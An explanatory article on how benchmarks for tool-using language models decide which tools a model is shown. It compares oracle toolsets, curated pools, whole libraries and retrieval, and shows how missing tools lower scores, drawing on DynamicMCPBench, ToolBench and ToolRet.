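# Oracle toolsets and large tool libraries in the evaluation of tool-using language models

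## What is an oracle toolset, and what else can a test give a model?

A tool-using language model can call functions in other software, for example to query a database, issue a payment or send a message, and then read the results. These functions are its tools. Companies build assistants and agents on this ability, and researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

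Whoever writes such a benchmark has to decide which tools to give the model. A company may have a thousand tools while a given task needs three. The tester can provide only those three, mix them with others, provide all thousand, or make the model search. The first option is an *oracle toolset*, which contains exactly the tools the task needs, picked by someone who already knows the solution. (In computer science, "oracle" usually means a source that supplies right answers.) The same model can score very differently under different options, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the tester used.

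### How a tool call works

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund and a confirmation email. The task needs three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The shop's *tool library*, all the tools that exist in this setting, holds 1,000.

The model receives each tool as text, in a *tool schema* that gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the arguments. The shop's application sends the model some schemas along with the customer's message. The model replies with a structured request, for instance `look_up_order` with the customer's email address as the argument. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request consists of an identifier, the tool's name and the input. Other software, not the model, runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, as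 Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The conversation now contains the order number and price, so the model can request `issue_refund` and, after receiving the outcome, request `send_email`.

Each round sends the model everything again. In the example in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the follow-up request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the output of that call. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the code for its benchmark's loop, which is only a few lines long.

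A model knows about a tool only if the tool's schema is in its prompt, and every schema takes up space. The schemas for MCPVerse's 552 tools fill more than 147,000 tokens (the word fragments models read), or roughly 270 tokens per tool. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 tools would need about 270,000 tokens before the customer's first message.

Libraries of this size have become easy to assemble because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a group of tools in a uniform format, and any compatible application can connect to it. Before MCP, each platform relied on its own connectors, according to Lei and colleagues. Connecting one more server can add dozens of tools, some with the same names as tools on another server.

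### Five exposure conditions

The *candidate set* is the set of tools shown to the model for a task or at a given step. The *exposure condition* is the rule that determines which tools are in that set. A *gold tool* is a tool the benchmark's annotation marks as needed for the task, and a *distractor* is a tool in the candidate set that the task does not need.

With an oracle toolset, the model handling the refund sees only three schemas. It still has to look up the order before refunding it, copy the right order number into the right field, and stop once the email has been sent. But the presence of `send_email` hints that it should send a confirmation, and the absence of other tools means it can't call one the task doesn't need. Three tools can be arranged in six orders, while a library of 1,000 allows almost a billion ordered sequences of three different tools. Models don't pick at random,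 but the comparison gives some idea of how much work the annotator has already done.

A *curated pool* still guarantees that the gold tools are present but adds some distractors, so the model has to choose. For the refund, the distractors might be `issue_store_credit`, `exchange_item`, `cancel_order`, `send_sms` and `refund_status`, making eight tools in all. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of about this size for its main ranking, and half of the distractors share a name with a tool on another server. A distractor picked because it closely resembles a gold tool is a *hard negative*. Ordinary business software can contain very similar tools. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the tools for returning and for exchanging a delivered order take the same arguments, except that an exchange also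 needs the identifiers of the new items.

Showing the *whole library* removes the annotator's help. The prompt contains all 1,000 schemas, including the three gold tools, and the model must pick from the full list while reading a very long prompt. This can be expensive or impossible. Kamiński and colleagues exposed all 1,168 tools of their library to only one model, because each request was 10 to 30 times as long as in any other condition. In 2025, some commercial interfaces also limited the number of tools. Lei and colleagues give the limits as 128 for GPT-4o and 512 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

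Many systems therefore put a *retriever*, a search component, between the library and the model. In *top-k retrieval*, the retriever compares the request with the text of every tool and passes on the k tools that rank highest. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning, then ranks the tools by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the request's. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) sets k to five by default, and Kamiński and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32. For the broken kettle, a retriever with k = 5 might return `issue_refund`, `refund_status`, `issue_store_credit`, `send_email` and `send_sms`. The customer never mentioned looking anything up, so `look_up_order` may well rank twentieth. Without that tool, the model cannot finish the task however good it is, so the final score depends on the retriever's ability as well as the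 model's.

Under *agentic tool search*, the model starts with little more than a search tool. It has to notice what it lacks, such as an order number, write a query like "find order by customer", read the returned schemas, and search again if they don't help. It can still find only the tools that the search component returns. In a hybrid approach, used in one side experiment of MCPVerse, the model first describes the servers it wants, and the retriever then mounts the five best matches.

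| Exposure condition | Candidate set for the refund | Who does the finding | Choosing among tools | Can a needed tool be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle toolset | 3 gold tools | The annotator | Hardly tested | No |
| Curated pool | 3 gold tools, 5 distractors | The annotator | Tested on a small scale | No |
| Whole library | All 1,000 tools | The model, by reading | Tested in full | No |
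| Top-k retrieval | The 5 highest-ranked tools | The retriever | Tested, mostly among lookalikes | Yes |
| Agentic tool search | A search tool, then whatever it returns | The model and the retriever together | Tested at each search | Yes |

All five conditions test whether a model can fill in arguments, order its calls and stop at the right moment, though a model that never receives `issue_refund` cannot show that it can use that tool. The last column concerns another ability, declining, which means recognising that the available tools will not do the job and telling the customer so. A test that supplies every needed tool gives the model no reason to decline, unless the tester adds tasks that no tool can solve.

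All of this assumes that the annotation correctly identifies the tools a task needs, which can be hard when several tools do the same job. Kamiński and colleagues score a run by its effects (a record changed, a value obtained), and for 15.5% of the effects that call for a tool they list two or more interchangeable tools, in one case twelve. An oracle toolset built from a single recorded solution leaves out the alternatives. Annotations written for scoring can also omit tools that a task needs. τ-bench's annotations list only the actions that change the database, because Yao and colleagues score a run mainly by the database's final state. An oracle toolset drawn from such a list would contain `issue_refund` but not `look_up_order`.

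### Early benchmarks

Most of these conditions go back to 2023. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places the first benchmarks of this kind in the period when researchers began training models to use tools rather than prompting them to, and when growing libraries made tool selection a separate problem.

For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) interviewed some 500 prospective users and concluded that the number of tools matters. Descriptions of two or three tools all fit into the prompt, but with hundreds, at the input lengths of the time, the model had to retrieve suitable ones first. (Much of this literature calls a tool an API, short for application programming interface.) Their evaluation set has 73 tools and 314 dialogues. In 214 of the dialogues, the model knows the relevant tools from the start. The other 100 use an early and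 rather strict form of agentic tool search. Before each call to another tool, the model must condense the user's demand into a few keywords and call a special tool named API Search, which returns only the closest match.

A month later, *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared an oracle with real retrievers. Its 1,645 tools were machine-learning models on three public hubs. The model under test read a request, with or without one page of documentation, and had to write the matching call. The page came from BM25 (which ranks texts by shared words), GPT-Index (which relied on an OpenAI model) or an oracle that always supplied the right page. On the HuggingFace hub, GPT-4 scored 19.8% with no documentation and slightly less, 16.5%, with BM25, which could supply the wrong page. It scored 44.6% with GPT-Index and 85.1% with the oracle.

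The forty-point gap between GPT-Index and the oracle is an extreme case. On Torch Hub, the smallest of the three, the gap was seven points (59.1% against 66.1%). The retrievers gave the model only their top result, so a single miss left it without the right page. On HuggingFace, GPT-4 only had to name the right domain to be marked correct, which is much easier than writing a complete and correct call. Patil and colleagues included the oracle partly to see how much a better retriever could help, and partly to represent users who know which tool they want and need help only in calling it. People still defend oracle testing on both grounds.

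ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), contains 16,464 APIs from a commercial marketplace, but no model under test received them all. To create each task, Qin and colleagues sampled a few APIs and had ChatGPT write an instruction that used some of them. At test time, each model received the sampled set, which the paper calls the "oracle" APIs. Since the instruction may need only some of these APIs, the set is a curated pool by the stricter definition. MCPVerse also has an "Oracle" mode, but it selects whole servers, so it can include tools the task doesn't need. Readers therefore can't tell from an "oracle" label in a results table whether distractors were present.

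Qin and colleagues also ran their own model, ToolLLaMA, with the top five APIs from a retriever they had trained. It passed 67.3% of tasks with these APIs and 66.7% with the annotated set. Their explanation is that the library is so large that the retriever often found an API that suited the task better than the annotated one. The result has not generalized. When Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, replaced ToolBench's annotated sets with the output of several standard retrievers, the agent's performance dropped substantially.

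### How many tools benchmarks show

The size of a library is a poor guide to how many tools a model faces at once. Lei and colleagues compiled the maximum number of tools for a single task in several well-known benchmarks as of 2025. The table below gives their counts for six of these benchmarks, including ToolSandbox, which simulates the tools of a mobile phone, and the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-v3). It adds the library sizes and a more recent benchmark, DynamicMCPBench.

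| Benchmark | Tools in the library | Most tools shown for one task |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 73 | 8 |
| τ-bench | 28, in two domains | 15 |
| ToolBench | 16,464 | 17 |
| ToolSandbox | 34 | 34 |
| BFCL-v3 | 76 | 37 |
| MCPVerse | 552 | 552 |
| DynamicMCPBench | 1,168 | about 8 in the main ranking, 1,168 in a side experiment |

ToolBench's multi-tool tasks draw on at most five marketplace tools with three APIs each, so the model gets up to 15 APIs, plus two functions for ending a run, one to give an answer and one to give up. The retail domain of τ-bench also has 15 tools, seven that change the database and eight that do not, and *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, gives the same count. Retail is one of the benchmark's original domains. Later releases added telecom and banking domains and a voice mode, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast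 Asian languages.

A small toolset can be a complete library or a selection from a larger one. In τ-bench, the 15 tools are everything a retail agent has. The 17 tools a model gets in ToolBench are about a thousandth of the library, and someone selected them with the task in mind. Shi and colleagues report that most earlier work pre-selects tools in this way, with 10 to 20 relevant ones per task. Their own collection, merged from more than 30 datasets, contains 43,000 tools.

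### One success or several in a row

The usual score is *pass@1*, the rate of success on a single attempt, averaged over tasks. A shop that processes thousands of refunds also cares whether the agent succeeds every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k*, the share of tasks that a model solves in all of k attempts. (*Pass@k*, common in programming tests, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k, while pass^k falls.) If a model succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

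If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its estimated pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, three successes in four attempts give a pass^3 of 1/4, because only one of the four possible sets of three attempts contains only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Measured scores fall much more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt in 2024. With independent attempts, it would succeed eight times in a row on 2% of tasks, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. Qwen3.7-Max, the leading model in DynamicMCPBench, has a pass@1 of 58.9%. Independence would imply a pass^3 of 20%, but the measured figure is 51.2%.

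Pass^3 can be higher than the cube of pass@1 because tasks differ in difficulty, and all attempts at a task share its wording, tools and traps. If a model always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, its pass@1 and pass^3 are both 80%. If it always solves five and solves each of the other five 60% of the time, pass@1 is still 80%, but pass^3 is about 61%. With the same pass@1, pass^3 would fall to 51% only if every task were equally hard for the model. *SEATauBench* measures consistency by the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1. That ratio is 0.87 for Qwen3.7-Max on DynamicMCPBench, and would be 0.64 for a model with an 80% chance of solving every task.

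The exposure condition affects this ratio too. A retriever that works from the customer's message alone will normally return the same five tools on every attempt. If `look_up_order` is not among them, all three attempts fail, and the model looks consistent only because the retriever returned the same tools each time. A model that writes its own searches may phrase them differently each time, and so find the tool on one attempt and miss it on the next.

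## How much does the score fall when the needed tools are no longer handed over?

To measure the drop, a tester has to give the same models the same tasks and change only the available tools. The fullest such comparison is an experiment that Kamiński and colleagues ran on DynamicMCPBench. Their four models solved 37% to 54% of the tasks with a curated pool of about eight tools, but only 21% to 31% when a retriever chose the eight tools. Most of the loss comes from tasks for which the retriever missed a needed tool, in large part because of the benchmark's scoring rule.

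### What counts as solving a task

Language models write DynamicMCPBench's tasks. One model reads the tools on some MCP servers and invents a realistic goal, which an explorer agent pursues on the live servers. If the explorer succeeds, a model from another family converts the record of its calls into a task with two parts: a request that doesn't name any tools and a list of effects that a solution has to produce.

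In one example, a user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google by their latest ticker information, quarterly earnings and a year of share prices. The explorer used four different tools, including `download` for the share prices, but the list of required effects also allows `get_price_history`, which has the same effect. A program checks each run against the list and passes it if every effect is there, in an acceptable order, and the model took no action that the task forbids.

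All models work with recorded server responses, so they face the same data. However, a call with no close counterpart in the recording returns an error, so a model that finds a new route to the goal fails. When human annotators reviewed one model's runs, they agreed with 488 of the grading program's 514 passes but would have passed 230 of the 461 cases it failed. The scores are therefore too low as measures of ability, and it is safer to compare them with each other than to rely on their absolute values.

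Nearly all models score poorly on tasks that need long chains of tools. Across the 24 models in the main ranking, average pass^3 was 39% on tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more.

### The exposure experiment

Kamiński and colleagues fixed a set of 150 tasks in advance, 50 from each of these three length groups. They tested one model each from the Claude Haiku, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen families. In some conditions, an embedding retriever passed on the top 4, 8, 16 or 32 tools. In another, a two-stage router picked servers first and then tools on those servers. They also gave MiniMax-M3 all 1,168 tools at once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

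| Candidate set | Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated pool, about 8 tools | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Top 4 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Top 8 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| Top 16 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| Top 32 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Two-stage router | 28.0 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Whole library, 1,168 tools | – | – | 36.0 | – |

Every model scored highest with the curated pool. Showing the models more of the retriever's results helped, but even with 32 tools they scored 7 to 14 points lower than with the curated pool. The router did about as well as top-16 retrieval.

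### Missing tools and extra tools

A model that loses its curated pool may lack a tool it needs, or it may have all the needed tools but have to pick them out from many others. To distinguish these problems, Kamiński and colleagues reran the retriever without any model and checked which tools it returned for each task. They counted a task as reachable if the candidate set held at least one acceptable tool for every required effect. The share of reachable tasks, called *reachability*, was 36.7% for the top 4 tools, 48.0% for the top 8, 62.7% for the top 16 and 75.3% for the top 32. It is 100% for the whole library by definition. These figures are the same for all four models because the retriever used only the request.

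MiniMax-M3 is the one model with results in all the conditions needed to separate the two problems:

- Going from the curated pool to the top 8 keeps the number of tools at about eight, but 52% of the tasks now lack a tool. The score falls from 44.0% to 24.0%, a *retrieval loss* of 20.0 points.
- Going from the curated pool to the whole library keeps every needed tool, but the list grows from about eight tools to 1,168. The score falls from 44.0% to 36.0%, a *distraction loss* of 8.0 points.

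With this model and retriever, the missing tools lowered the score two and a half times as much as more than a thousand extra tools did.

The curated pool and the top 8 are not perfectly comparable. Elsewhere in the paper, Kamiński and colleagues describe the curated pool as the needed tools plus eight distractors, which would make it larger than eight. If so, the extra tools made the curated condition slightly harder, and the measured retrieval loss is, if anything, an underestimate. The curated pool's distractors also differ in kind from the tools a retriever returns, but this probably matters little, because changing the kind of distractor hardly affected accuracy in a separate test on the same benchmark.

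MiniMax-M3 solved only one more task with the top 32 tools (36.7%) than with the whole library (36.0%), but its failures had different causes. With 32 tools, 37 of the 150 tasks lacked a needed tool, and the model solved about 49% of the other 113. With the whole library, every task had the tools it needed, but the model solved only 36%. A developer could not tell from the totals alone whether to improve the search or shorten the list.

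### Success as a product

The pass rate under retrieval is a weighted average of the rates on reachable and unreachable tasks. Of 1,905 attempts at unreachable tasks, exactly one passed, so the second part is practically zero and a simple product remains:

success = reachability × success on reachable tasks

With the top 8 tools, 72 of the 150 tasks (48%) were reachable, and no model solved any of the other 78 in all three attempts. Each model's pass^3 over all 150 tasks was therefore 48% of its pass^3 on the reachable ones. Qwen solved 38 of the 72 reachable tasks in all three attempts, or 52.8%, which gives 25.3% overall. Haiku's pass^3 was 40.3% on the reachable tasks and 19.3% overall, Kimi's was 45.8% and 22.0%, and MiniMax's was 41.7% and 20.0%.

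That near-zero rate is mostly a consequence of the scoring rule. A run passes only if it calls an accepted tool for each effect that needs one, and a model can call only the tools in its candidate set. The figure of 1 in 1,905 is therefore little evidence of how resourceful the models were. The experiment's main finding is how often this retriever left a task without all the tools it needed. Some of those cases were unavoidable, because the top 4 results cannot cover a task that needs five different tools.

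Dividing the single-attempt scores by reachability gives the success rate on reachable tasks in each condition:

| Candidate set | Reachable tasks, of 150 | Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 55 | 45% | 58% | 49% | 62% |
| Top 8 | 72 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 64% |
| Top 16 | 94 | 38% | 53% | 50% | 61% |
| Top 32 | 113 | 38% | 46% | 49% | 53% |
| Whole library | 150 | – | – | 36% | – |

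MiniMax's overall score doubled between the top 4 and the top 32 because more tasks came within reach. Its success on reachable tasks stayed at about 50%, while the other three models' fell by 7 to 12 points. The longer lists may have distracted them, or the tasks that became reachable with those lists may have been harder.

The right comparison for Qwen's 52.8% is the same model's curated score on the same 72 tasks. Reachable tasks tend to have shorter chains, which are easier for other reasons too, so an average over all tasks, such as the 51.2% that Qwen3.7-Max scored in the main ranking, can't show whether retrieval does harm once the tools are there.

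The size of this bias can be estimated. If reachability were unrelated to difficulty, and the models did as well on reachable tasks as with the curated pool, the top-8 scores would be 48% of the curated ones, or 17.9% for Haiku, 20.5% for Kimi, 21.1% for MiniMax and 25.9% for Qwen. The measured scores were three to five points higher, as one would expect if the retriever did best on the easier tasks. Kamiński and colleagues also give top-8 reachability by chain length, as 82.7% for short chains, 55.9% for medium and 50.2% for long. These figures average 62.9% over three equal groups, not 48.0%, so they must count something else, perhaps single effects instead of whole tasks. They still show that reachability falls as chains get longer.

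### What happens to a leaderboard

The higher a model scored with the curated pool, the more points it lost with the top 8 tools: Qwen fell by 23.3, MiniMax by 20.0, Kimi by 18.0 and Haiku by 16.0. The gap between the best and worst models was 16.7 points with the curated pool, 9.3 with the top 8 and 6.0 with the top 4. Qwen's lead over the runner-up shrank from 10.0 points with the curated pool to 1.3 with the top 4, or two tasks out of 150.

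Kamiński and colleagues attribute this to a shared ceiling on the models that would otherwise have scored above it. The product formula explains it more simply. With the top 8, Haiku kept 57% of its curated score, Kimi 58%, MiniMax 55% and Qwen 57%. Every model lost a similar proportion of its score, which amounts to more points when the score is higher.

The models' ranking changed less than the gaps between their scores. Qwen came first and Haiku last in every condition that included all four models, while Kimi and MiniMax, which started 1.3 points apart, changed places several times. Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance. If the results are treated as independent samples, separating Qwen from Haiku as clearly as with the curated pool would take about two and a half times as many tasks with the top 8 tools, and about five times as many with the top 4. Showing more tools does not steadily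 restore the gap, which was 14.0 points with the top 16 and 11.3 with the top 32.

When tools must be retrieved, a leaderboard measures the retriever as much as the models, so Kamiński and colleagues keep the curated pool for their main ranking. They accept that this ranking doesn't carry over to a product whose agent must first find its tools. They want every pass rate to be published with its exposure condition, meaning which tools the model was shown.

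The compressed scores are still useful to someone running such a product. With the top 8 tools, replacing Haiku with Qwen gained 14 tasks out of 150. Giving Qwen 32 tools instead of 8 gained another 14. A leaderboard with a curated pool would have shown the benefit of the better model but not of the longer list.

### How firm the numbers are

With 150 tasks, each score in the experiment has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points, and the difference between two scores is less certain. If the scores are treated as independent samples, MiniMax's retrieval loss is 20 points, ± about 10, and its distraction loss is 8 points, ± about 11. Both conditions used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The evidence for the distraction loss is much weaker than for the retrieval loss, because its interval includes zero and it comes from a single model.

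The retrieval loss appeared in all four models, and an earlier experiment also found it with a different draw of 150 tasks from the same benchmark. In that draw, the same model and retriever scored 57.3% with the curated pool and 36.7% with the retriever's top 8, a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 23.3 in the later draw. The finding that stronger models lose more is less secure, because four models would fall into that exact order by chance once in 24 times.

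However, Kamiński and colleagues tried only one retriever and one router, and a second sample of tasks would not show how a different retriever would perform. A better retriever would raise reachability and therefore the score, but probably by less than the formula implies, because the newly reachable tasks would tend to be harder.

### Earlier and later comparisons

Shi and colleagues found a smaller drop on ToolBench in 2025. On one group of tasks, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points, to 50.6%, when an off-the-shelf embedding model retrieved the tools. They then trained several retrievers on more than 200,000 examples of requests and matching tools. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA solved more tasks with these retrievers, which is good evidence that poor retrieval had limited their performance.

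*ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss for GPT-3.5 on ToolBench, from 53.0% with the annotated tools to 42.4% with a retriever. But the second version of ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench, scored 42.9% with the annotated tools and 43.3% with the same retriever. The paper's own model, also called ToolOmni, is a small model trained to search for tools. It scored 54.7% with the annotated tools and 54.1% using its own searches.

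Substitutes in ToolBench's large library may again explain the small losses, since Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether a run had solved the task and did not require particular tools. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, split requests into single steps and had language models look for equivalents of the annotated tools in a collection that draws on ToolBench and other datasets. They found at least one alternative for 67.9% of the steps. When they gave an agent equivalent sets instead of the annotated ones on 568 ToolBench tasks, its pass rate was 3.5 to 6.5 points higher in every category, so the annotated set is evidently not an upper limit on performance.

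This also matters for DynamicMCPBench, which accepts only one tool for most of its tool effects. If the retriever returned a suitable tool that was not on its list of accepted tools, the task counted as unreachable and the run failed, so part of the 20-point retrieval loss could come from the annotation. It is hard to know how much, because the libraries differ and the language models that Zhu and colleagues used judged whether tools were equivalent from their descriptions, without running them.

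Scores fall most on tasks whose later steps have little in common with the request. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026) combined the tools of two benchmarks into a library of 1,897. Of these, 1,665 came from PlanBench-XL, whose made-up retail tasks each take at least five calls, and 232 came from MCP-Atlas, which uses real MCP servers. On 75 tasks from each benchmark, they compared an oracle toolset with the top 50, 250 and 500 tools from a single search. The table gives success rates in percent. An MCP-Atlas task counts as solved if the answer covers at least 75% of the expected claims.

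| Candidate set | PlanBench-XL: GPT-6 Luna | PlanBench-XL: Gemini 3.8 Flash | PlanBench-XL: GLM-5.3 Flash | MCP-Atlas: GPT-6 Luna | MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3.8 Flash | MCP-Atlas: GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold tools only | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Top 250 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| Top 500 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 61.3 |

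On PlanBench-XL, two models went from a perfect score to zero. In a typical task, the user gives a shipment number and a customer's name and asks when a refund was completed. The agent must use the shipment to find the order, then the return request, an internal review and finally the refund, before it can look up the time. As in the broken kettle example, the request does not mention the intermediate steps, and the top 50 tools never included a complete route. When Mazhar and colleagues ran all 327 tasks with GPT-6 Luna, no method, including those that search repeatedly, solved more than 12% of the tasks for which a complete route never became visible, which is a strict limit, though less strict than DynamicMCPBench's.

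On MCP-Atlas, the gap between the best and worst models did not always shrink. With the top 50, it grew slightly, from 21.3 points to 24.0, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, lost the most (21.3 points). With the top 250 and top 500, the gap was only 10.7 points. Seventy-five tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from these changes, but another test from the same paper suggests why gaps might grow. In that test, the models received all the gold tools for PlanBench-XL together with about 40 "blockers", tools that fail or mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 100% to 96% and GLM-5.3 Flash to 92%, but GPT-6 Luna fell from 76% to 48%, so the gap between best and worst doubled from 24 points to 48. Missing tools narrow the gap because they stop every model at the same tasks, but extra tools can widen it if weaker models are more easily misled.

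Distractors can also lower the score more than having to search does. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, studied skills, which are folders of written instructions and helper files that an agent can load, not tools in the strict sense. On 84 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.2% when it had the skills written for each task, and 43.5% when other skills were added to bring the total to five. When it had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills that included the right ones, it solved 40.1%. The distractors lowered the score by 7.7 points, and the search lowered it by only 3.4 more.

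The opposite happened on DynamicMCPBench, probably because the two benchmarks differ in how much a task depends on the missing item. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 35% of the tasks here with no skills at all, so it would have kept most of its score even if its search had found nothing useful. It also did not always use the skills it had, loading all of the right ones in 49% of runs without distractors and 31% with them.

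## How often does a search return every tool a task needs?

As of late 2026, a good retriever puts every needed tool in its first ten results for about half of the requests in ToolRet, a tool-search benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in 2025. More than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool. For requests that need four or more, the five retrievers in one comparison did so between 8% and 17% of the time. The large retrieval loss on DynamicMCPBench is therefore probably not specific to its retriever.

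### How a retriever ranks tools

The simplest retrievers match words. BM25 raises a tool's score for each word of the request that appears in the tool's text. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long texts count for less. BM25 will probably find `issue_refund` if the customer with the broken kettle asks for "a refund", but it may not if the customer asks for "my money back".

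An embedding retriever can match a request to a tool even when their wording differs. It compares the request's embedding, a, with each tool's embedding, b, using cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity between requests and their matching tools relative to mismatched pairs, so "money back" and "refund" end up close together. Because a neural network embeds each text separately, the system can compute all the tools' embeddings in advance and process only the request when it arrives.

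Reading the request and the tool descriptions separately also loses detail. *MagicSelector* (2026), a paper on tool search from the phone maker Honor, points to tools whose descriptions look alike but whose inputs or effects differ. Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the request together with one tool's description and scores the pair. Running it on a whole library would take too long, so it only reorders the leading candidates and can't recover a tool that the first stage missed.

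Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe a commercial system that uses all three methods. Their company, Arcade, offers about 8,200 tools. BM25 and an embedding model pick the candidates, and a re-ranker reorders them. The median ranking time is 131 milliseconds, so speed is not the main difficulty.

### Why tools are harder to find than documents

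People usually search for a document by describing what it contains, but a person with a task describes the result they want, often in words that the tool's developer never used. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for word sequences that two texts share. The score averaged 0.06 between ToolRet's requests and their tools, compared with 0.34 for MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions and passages. Some tool names don't help either. According to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), a tool for questions about time dilation in MetaTool, another benchmark, has a name like `reflect_notes`. BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of MetaTool's requests, and a small embedding model did so for 60%.

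A task can also need tools that the request does not imply, as the refund needs `look_up_order`, and better matching of meanings does not solve this problem. Such dependencies are common in business software. Of 1,181 tools that Arcade built itself, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call produces.

### Recall, completeness and nDCG

Take again the top five for the kettle: `issue_refund`, `refund_status`, `issue_store_credit`, `send_email` and `send_sms`. Researchers commonly score such a list in three ways:

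- *Recall@k* is the share of the gold tools that appear in the top k. The list has two of three, so recall@5 is 67%.
- *Completeness@k* is 1 if all the gold tools appear in the top k, and otherwise 0. Without `look_up_order`, completeness@5 is 0.
- *nDCG@k* also takes the order into account. A gold tool at rank j adds 1/log₂(j + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The score is the total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. Here the gold tools are in first and fourth place, so nDCG@5 is (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or 0.67.

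Two of the three scores look good, even though no model could complete the refund with these tools. Completeness, averaged over many requests, is the share of requests for which the retriever found every tool needed. DynamicMCPBench's reachability is similar, but it also accepts the interchangeable tools on the benchmark's list.

A search with high recall can still have low completeness. If a retriever found each needed tool independently with a probability of 76%, it would find both tools for 58% of two-tool tasks, but all six for only 19% of six-tool tasks. In practice, misses tend to cluster in the same requests, so completeness is usually higher than this calculation predicts. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps whose requests need a median of six functions, one search method had 76% recall and 30% completeness.

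That figure comes from Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, who also found that recall can improve with almost no effect on completeness. When a language model first split each AppWorld request into smaller ones, recall in the top 16 results rose from 19% to 42%, but completeness rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%. A developer who tracked only recall would miss that the search still left out at least one necessary tool for 96% of requests.

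Zhang then tested how this affects task completion. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each of 60 AppWorld tasks twice, once with an oracle toolset and once with the top 16 functions from the COLT retriever. For 21 of the tasks, COLT had returned every function the task needed.

| Tasks | Solved with the oracle toolset | Solved with the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete set in the top 16 (21 tasks) | 20 | 21 |
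| Something missing from the top 16 (39 tasks) | 26 | 2 |
| All 60 tasks | 46 | 23 |

The tasks with incomplete sets were harder, since the agent failed a third of them even with the oracle toolset. But difficulty can't explain why it solved 26 of these tasks with the oracle toolset and only 2 with the incomplete sets. The agent could not call functions outside its candidate set, so it usually failed when a needed function was missing, much as on DynamicMCPBench. When the set included every needed function, the extra functions did no visible harm. Recall and nDCG would separate the two groups less clearly, because a list with five of six needed functions scores well on both.

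### What ToolRet found in 2025

ToolRet contains 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. Shi and colleagues took both from existing tool-use datasets. They grouped similar requests and sampled from each group to avoid repetition, and they merged identical toolsets. About two thirds of the requests call for web APIs. The rest call for code functions or for "customized apps", which are described in free text. In the main setting, the retriever receives only the request and ranks the entire library.

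NV-Embed-v1, the best embedding model, had an average nDCG@10 of 33.8 on a scale of 0 to 100 and a completeness@10 of 32.1%. BM25 had an nDCG of 22.3 and a completeness of 22.2%. ColBERT, a neural retriever that does well on ordinary document search, had a lower nDCG than BM25. Re-ranking NV-Embed's results with the best re-ranker raised completeness to 34.1%, the highest in the test, but another re-ranker lowered nDCG from 33.8 to 28.9.

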